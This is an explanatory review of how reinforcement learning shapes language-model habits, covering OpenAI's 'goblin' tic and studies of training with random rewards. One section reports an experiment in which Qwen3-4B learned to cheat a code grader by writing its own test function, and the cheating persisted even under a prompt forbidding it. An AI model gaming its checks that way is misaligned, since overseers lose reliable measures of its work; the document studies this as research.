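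GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise in March 2026. Some users complained that the word turned up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. This time the company broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that gives ChatGPT a different system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The Nerdy prompt asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT:

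(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creature words dropped. The drop is weak evidence that the model itself changed, because withdrawing a prompt that produces two thirds of the mentions would remove most of them even if the weights stayed the same. Mentions then rose again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

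### The reward under the Nerdy prompt

A model told to be playful will probably use more whimsical metaphors without any special reward, so the prompt explains part of the concentration, but not why mentions kept growing from one release to the next. To find out why, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

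The comparison is well chosen, because algorithms such as GRPO also learn from differences in score between responses to the same prompt. (OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm.)

It is less clear why the outputs with creature words scored higher. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the response again would show how much the word itself affected the score. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) ran a test of this kind on four reward models, using sentences that contained a "rather than" clause. All four scored the sentences higher with the clause than without it, but a different clause of the same length produced most of the same gain.

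The 76.2% figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the score differences. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the words. If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to favour the words or not, 16 or more would favour them only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The typical score difference could still be small, but reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour, as it did with long answers.

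OpenAI also doesn't explain how the reward came to favour creature words. Mother Jones describes human evaluators ranking the responses, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any, and a language model may have done the judging. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a reward model learned to favour the words from human comparisons or a language model rated them as fitting the nerdy personality.

### Mentions without the Nerdy prompt

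OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt. To test whether the habit was spreading to other responses, it tracked mentions of creature words during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by "nearly the same relative proportion" in both, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt.

A change shared by all prompts would produce equal relative growth. Suppose training adds δ to the logit of "goblin", treated here as a single token, under every prompt. Because the word is rare, its probability is multiplied by about exp(δ). With δ = 1.1, it triples, for instance (using invented rates) from 0.3% to 0.9% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.004% to 0.012% without it. The word becomes more common in both cases but remains 75 times as likely with the Nerdy prompt as without it.

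Figures from ChatGPT's actual use look quite different. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the changes in "goblin" mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

| Personality | Change in mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

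If these are changes in mentions per response, the ratio between Nerdy and Default grew about 24-fold, so the habit came to depend much more on the prompt. This may be consistent with the training samples, which may cover only one stage of training, whereas two releases of ChatGPT differ in many ways. But OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures, and the transfer to the default personality looks modest in the production figures. The habit grew most in the personalities that sound closest to Nerdy. It could have transferred more easily to similar prompts, or there could just be more occasions to mention a goblin in a quirky response.

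The parallel rise could also have another cause. Both sets of samples came from the same model as it trained, and any other reward that favored whimsical writing would have raised creature mentions in both. Ruling this out would take two training runs from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and OpenAI does not report such a comparison.

### The loop through supervised data

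OpenAI proposes that later training amplified the habit, because the company reuses some of the model's *rollouts*, the responses it generates during reinforcement learning, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The evidence differs from step to step:

| Proposed step | Evidence in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| The reward favours a playful style | this was its purpose |
| Some rewarded responses contain creature words | measured in the comparison of outputs |
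| The words become more common in rollouts | measured with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Rollouts become supervised training data | a search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples with the words, but the account doesn't trace where they came from |
| Training on them makes the words likelier still | inferred |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents the loop as the established reason the habit spread. OpenAI says more cautiously that later training "can spread or reinforce" a rewarded tic.

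The loop would explain well how the habit passed from one model to the next, since a new model can imitate the old one's responses without ever receiving the Nerdy reward. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused responses kept their Nerdy prompt. If they lost it, supervised training directly taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, and the habit didn't need to transfer between prompts. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 received the Nerdy reward before the company removed it, so the search doesn't show how much of that model's habit came from this data.

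### Goblins in small models

The incident prompted a controlled experiment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to mention goblins when they answered ordinary questions. They varied the system prompt during training and then tested each model under many others. One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In one part of the study, they trained models under a persona prompt, under no system prompt (the default), or under the default first and a persona second:

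| Training | Goblin mentions under the persona prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| default only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| default, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a model to use a word under one personality does not automatically spread the word to the others. When the model was trained under only one persona, the habit stayed almost entirely confined to that persona. This was also true of the Nerdy prompt, with a gap of 61.9 points between it and the other prompts.

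The last row fits OpenAI's account better. After a model had learned the habit under the default prompt, further training under a persona raised mentions outside that persona from 46.4% to 68.0%. If creature words had already entered ChatGPT's general training data, later training on the Nerdy personality could have spread them in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues think that all of a model's personas build on a shared default persona, and that a habit spreads when training changes this shared part. To test this, they measured how far the model's internal activations under each training prompt were from those under the default. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay more confined to those prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

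These goblin models learned from examples, whereas ChatGPT's habit began with a reward. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader the model could cheat by supplying its own test function. They trained it only under a system prompt describing an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

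A rewarded habit can therefore spread from one prompt to others, but cheating may spread more readily than the use of a particular word. In the supervised runs with persona prompts alone, cheating reached 27.0% under other prompts, against 0.4% for goblins. No experiment has yet rewarded creature words only under a persona prompt, which would be the closest match to the incident.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

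Arena, which has its own traffic from GPT models, plotted their use of words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" over time and confirmed the phenomenon. According to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena said it gave the models no instruction against such words. This independently supports the habit's existence, but such data can't identify the reward behind it.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also describes a quick test of five GPT models, with about ten responses per question. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and ten of its replies about fantasy and adventure mentioned no goblins. The post took this as evidence against an origin in RLHF, until OpenAI's explanation appeared. The evidence was weak because the sample was so small. If 1% of responses mention a goblin, ten responses will contain none about 90% of the time. The test also asked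 mostly for single words, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors.

The size of the habit is just as hard to check, because OpenAI reports increases and shares but no absolute rates. A 175% rise could mean going from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses, or from 4 to 11 per hundred. Nobody outside the company can inspect the reward, the training samples or the supervised data.

Even so, the diagnosis is more specific than for most verbal tics. The best-known comparison is language models' overuse of "delve". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, the method of choosing words or the raw training data was responsible. Their results were consistent with a role for RLHF, but they left the cause open. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) mentions a follow-up on a Llama model that ties the overuse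 more directly to human feedback. Mother Jones compares the goblins with xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly raising "white genocide" in South Africa, but xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised modification, which would make it a different kind of failure.

### What each remedy changes

OpenAI took four measures, each of which acts on a different part of the system:

| Remedy | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
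|---|---|---|
| retiring the Nerdy personality | the prompts ChatGPT receives | the model's weights |
| removing the reward that favoured creatures | later reinforcement learning | habits already learned, and examples already in the supervised data |
| filtering creature words out of training data | what later models imitate | any reward for the words, and tics the filter doesn't cover |
| an instruction in Codex | responses in that one product | the model's weights, and other products |

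Removing the reward and filtering the data address the proposed causes, but both came too late for GPT-5.5. Filtering also requires knowing which words to look for. The company searched the data and found further tics in raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter strict enough to catch every tic would discard some good examples about animals.

The instruction for Codex begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for clearly relevant creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users noticed the instruction within days of GPT-5.5's release, and that the attention led to OpenAI's public explanation. Developers can add an instruction quickly, but it may not fully override what a model has learned. When Zhao and colleagues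 trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, a system prompt telling it to refuse them lowered its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%.

On 5 May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) described a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation, in which the phrases "the filesystem goblin" and "goblin math" appeared. One user's experience doesn't show that the changes to training failed, and if the model was GPT-5.5, it was trained before those changes.

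Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no list of words. While training the model under one prompt, they penalised it for moving away from its starting behaviour under the default prompt, which an ordinary KL penalty doesn't cover. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the extra penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In the programming experiment, it reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under all four test prompts and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but lost more of that gain.

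The method depends on the starting model not already having the habit. If supervised data had taught that model to mention goblins under the default prompt, the penalty would help preserve the habit.

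## Random rewards: what training strengthens when the reward carries no information

The reward behind ChatGPT's goblins gave higher scores to responses with creature words, so training made the model use those words more. A habit can also become more common when the reward is random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

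The random reward replaces an automatic check of the final answer, so these experiments involve no human preferences. They also concern a habit in the response, mainly writing Python code, rather than a cue in the prompt like the "[clinic]" tag.

### Five rewards, ten models

Shao and colleagues compared five rewards on the same training problems:

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, points |
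|---|---|---|
| correct answer | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| majority vote | its answer is the most common of 64 that the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| incorrect answer | its answer matches a particular wrong one | 24.1 |
| random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| format | it puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding incorrect answers may have improved the model because the responses that reached them contained mostly sound reasoning. The wrong answers were ones the model often gave, and many were close to the right ones. This explanation does not apply to rewards assigned by coin toss, which do not depend on the response.

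Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5. The gain at 0.001 is surprising because so few problems produce an update. GRPO updates the model using differences in reward between responses to the same problem, so a problem with no rewarded response has no effect. With 16 responses per problem, only about 1.6% of problems have a rewarded response, or about one in a batch of 64.

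The effect depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on nine other models. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with random rewards, though only after about 100 steps. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random and incorrect rewards, or got worse.

### Writing code without running it

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500 before training and in 95.6% after training with random rewards. The model had no way to run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted.

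This model's responses were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) If both rates had stayed the same while the share of responses with code rose to 95.6%, overall accuracy would have risen to about 59.5%, roughly half of the observed gain. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15.0 points, about 70% of the observed gain. So the code habit probably accounts for between half and 70% of the gain. Shao and colleagues mention that training also brings out less repetitive text, which is associated with higher accuracy too.

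The same habit lowers accuracy in other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its responses, but it was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. The Python sentence lowered its accuracy by 19.4 points. Training that strengthens whatever a model already does will therefore help some models and hurt others.

Correct rewards, which can distinguish useful code from useless code, affected Qwen2.5-Math-7B differently than random rewards did. The share of responses with code jumped at first, then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

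In another test, Shao and colleagues combined some of the rewards with a condition that the response contain no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if its gain had come from code. But the reward for incorrect answers still raised accuracy on MATH-500 as much as before, so writing code can't be the only habit involved.

Shao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of training dynamics, *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025), to support the idea that reinforcement learning in general mainly amplifies behaviour learned in pre-training.

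### How clipping could favour likely tokens

It is tempting to explain the gain by saying that a model that is usually right will usually collect its random rewards for right answers. But it will also miss most of its rewards on right answers. GRPO converts each reward r into an *advantage*, which compares it with the rewards of the other responses to the same problem:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

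When the rewards are random, the advantage A averages zero for every response, right or wrong. Training makes a response's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so the changes to any token's probability cancel on average. This agrees with the mixture model of fixed policies, where random rewards leave the mixture unchanged.

Shao and colleagues propose that a safety feature of the algorithm upsets this balance. GRPO generates a batch of responses and then updates the model several times on that batch, eight times in these runs. To stop the model from moving too far, it tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the batch. The objective for each token is

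min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Once a token with a positive advantage has a ratio above 1 + ε, raising it further gains nothing, and the upward push stops. Once a token with a negative advantage has a ratio below 1 − ε, the downward push stops. With random rewards, this leaves the following pushes:

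| Ratio ρ | Upward push (A > 0) | Downward push (A < 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 − ε | on | off | up |
| between the limits | on | on | zero |
| above 1 + ε | off | on | down |

Clipping therefore pulls a probability back whenever it strays outside the range. How much room a token has depends on how likely it was to begin with. Shao and colleagues work this out for ε = 0.2, the value they used:

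| Probability when the model wrote the batch | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The first token's upper limit is above 1, which no probability can exceed, so clipping never pushes that token down. Clipping pushes the second token down after its probability rises by only 0.004. Shao and colleagues conclude that likely tokens gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. If a model already tends to start a Python block, that tendency grows.

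As Shao and colleagues also note, clipping pushes the unlikely token *up* when its probability falls below 0.016. Such tokens therefore lose probability overall only if they reach the upper limit more often than the lower one. They probably do, but only slightly more often, because the upper limit is a little closer. Reaching it takes a rise by a factor of 1.2, while reaching the lower limit takes a fall by a factor of 1.25.

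The measurements partly support clipping as the explanation. The average probability of the tokens the model wrote increased during training with clipping and stayed about the same without it. Shao and colleagues also removed the effect of clipping in three ways, and none of these runs improved reliably over 650 steps. However, two of the methods made only one update per batch, which cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those runs may have trained too little. The third method removed clipping from the objective, but its results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy without clipping. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

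### Gains without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with nearly the same settings and came to the opposite conclusion. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. Clipping can't explain these gains, because without it the average push from random rewards is zero.

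Chen and colleagues also argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than the experiments because it compares typical sizes and ignores how updates accumulate. The unclipped part points in random directions and largely cancels, so after N updates it has moved the model by an amount proportional to √N, while a steady bias has moved it by an amount proportional to N. A bias 17 times smaller would therefore have moved the model as far after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The ratio alone therefore can't rule out the clipping account, though this calculation doesn't establish that account, since the true ratio may be far above 17 and the corrections from clipping may not all point the same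 way.

The two groups agree that clipping makes the model's responses more predictable. In Chen and colleagues' runs, responses became more varied without clipping. Accuracy could improve with or without it, so a model doesn't have to concentrate on its most likely responses to benefit from random rewards.

Chance might produce some of the gains. Suppose random updates move the log-odds of writing code up or down with equal probability, until nearly all responses contain code or nearly none do. If 65% of responses contain code at the start, the chance of reaching 95% before 5% is about 60%. Most runs would then show more code and higher accuracy, even though the updates don't favour code on average. A real network is more complicated, but this model is consistent with the erratic runs without clipping. It also implies that a few successful runs are weak evidence of a systematic push, because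 Shao and colleagues' four successful settings would all move towards more code by chance about 13% of the time.

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, which depends on how often the model is right. A random reward sometimes goes to a wrong response and sometimes misses a right one. They calculate how much credit right responses lose compared with training on correct rewards. If n of the G responses to a problem are right, the expected loss is

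n(G − n)/G

With 16 responses, this is 3 when 12 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues infer that random rewards damage stronger models less and are therefore more likely to improve them.

But the loss, n(G − n)/G, is also the total credit that right responses would receive from *correct* rewards. A random reward removes all of that credit on average, whatever the model's accuracy, so a stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. The formula also gives the same loss for 4 right responses as for 12. The variance of the loss shrinks in the same way as the loss itself, which can explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises.

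Chen and colleagues did find the pattern they wanted to explain. On a harder set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving, while the much stronger QwQ-32B improved early in training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't achieve similar gains on the original problems either.

### Memorised problems

The gains may also come from test problems that the model saw during pre-training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they continued it word for word:

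| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from only part of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This strongly suggests that Qwen's training data included the problems.

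Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues' results on two competition exams are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points to accuracy on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

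The Minerva Math results don't fit the contamination explanation. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, report that accuracy changed most on MATH-500 and Minerva Math, and they treat both as contaminated. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen could complete the wording of almost none of the Minerva problems. It might remember solutions without remembering the exact wording of the questions, though nobody has shown that it does. Shao and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which requires more than recalling an answer.

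The contamination and code-habit explanations are compatible, since the model may have seen many of these problems alongside Python solutions. They identify what training could strengthen, either a memory of the problems or a habit of writing code, but neither explains why a random reward would strengthen it. That requires a separate explanation, such as clipping or chance.

Yan and colleagues tried to locate where the network retrieves memorized answers. They copied internal activations from a trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. In Qwen, the effect stayed strong up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They found no such pattern in Llama. They interpret layers 18–20 as retrieving a stored answer and the later layers as adjusting to it.

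Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That group would also include any problem the model solved because it had switched to code, so the layers might instead be where it chooses a method. Another result is more specific to memory. Scaling particular neurons strengthened or weakened the gains on contaminated problem sets, and they report that general reasoning survived.

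The trained Qwen model also became more confident of the right answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text as a whole. This suggests that it was recalling the answers rather than understanding the problems better. But the models in that test were trained with a reward for incorrect answers, so random rewards may not have the same effect.

### Formatting and the starting score

Part of the improvement may come from a starting score that understated the model's ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, and Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped considerably when problems were wrapped in its official chat template, which marks the text as a conversation. Most of the gain during training brought accuracy back towards the level the model had already reached without the template before training. The model may have learned to cope with an unfamiliar format, which would also explain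 why a reward for boxed answers raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

Shao and colleagues similarly report in an appendix that the untrained model's score was so sensitive to the prompt that adding meaningless placeholder text could raise it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examine the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt, because adding examples requires no training.

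Formatting probably explains some gains on problems the model hasn't memorised. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found a small improvement that came from the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. If the answers had mattered, the three rewards should have helped with different questions. But a poor starting score, like contamination, doesn't explain why random rewards move the model towards the more successful format, since the Llama and OLMo models also had room to improve and mostly didn't.

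### The same responses and rewards, with different results

A more recent experiment, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the responses it is trained on. It used two versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers have published snapshots from throughout its training. The earlier version comes from the end of general pre-training. The later one was trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text, which increased its total training text by about a tenth of a per cent.

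Each version wrote a set of responses to arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to the responses and trained both versions on each set, with 16 runs per combination of version and set. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Mean gain, points | Mean gain without the best run |
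|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier version | earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| earlier version | later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| later version | earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| later version | later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

The most striking result, the run that reached 80%, accounts for nearly all of the average gain in its row, and the other 15 runs barely improved. The comparison on the later version's responses is much more reliable, because the later version gained more even with its best run excluded.

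This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how many correct responses go unrewarded, because that number was identical for the two versions. Contamination can't easily explain the gains either, because the problems were synthetic. Clipping might still play a part, since how often a token reaches the clipping limits depends on the model being trained.

Mao and colleagues attribute the later version's greater improvement to *reachability*, the best average performance that further training can get out of a model within a fixed budget. This describes the result more than it explains it, because reachability is itself defined by how well a model can perform after further training.

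Random rewards can raise average accuracy across runs without pushing models towards right answers. A model that starts at 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. If random updates shift its behaviour in no particular direction, a few runs with large gains can outweigh the losses in all the others. This limit on losses matters less for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%.

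Mao and colleagues also replaced the training problems with random tokens. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning in one condition and removed it in the other. The model, a slightly later snapshot of OLMo-2, had an accuracy of 20.5% on real problems. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, even though the training data contained no solvable problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

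Neither the instruction nor the reward contains any answers. The instruction presumably makes the model write something that looks like a solution, and random updates then change how the model writes solutions in general. When the prompt is only random tokens, nothing prompts the model to write such text, so the updates change behaviour that has little to do with arithmetic. If so, the training prompts help determine which habits a random reward can strengthen, even when they contain no cue for the model to follow.

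In some experiments, uninformative rewards don't help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward checks. In one study of code generation, models learned nothing once errors made the reward independent of correctness. In another study, reversing the reward on 40% of the questions did little damage, but reversing it on half of them stopped learning altogether.

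A larger experiment could test whether clipping has a systematic effect or the changes are due to chance. Researchers would train many runs with and without clipping on newly generated problems, use the same number of updates in both groups, and measure starting accuracy with the prompt that works best for the model. If clipping is responsible, a habit such as writing code should become more common on average only in the runs with clipping, whereas chance should make it more common in some runs and rarer in others under both conditions.
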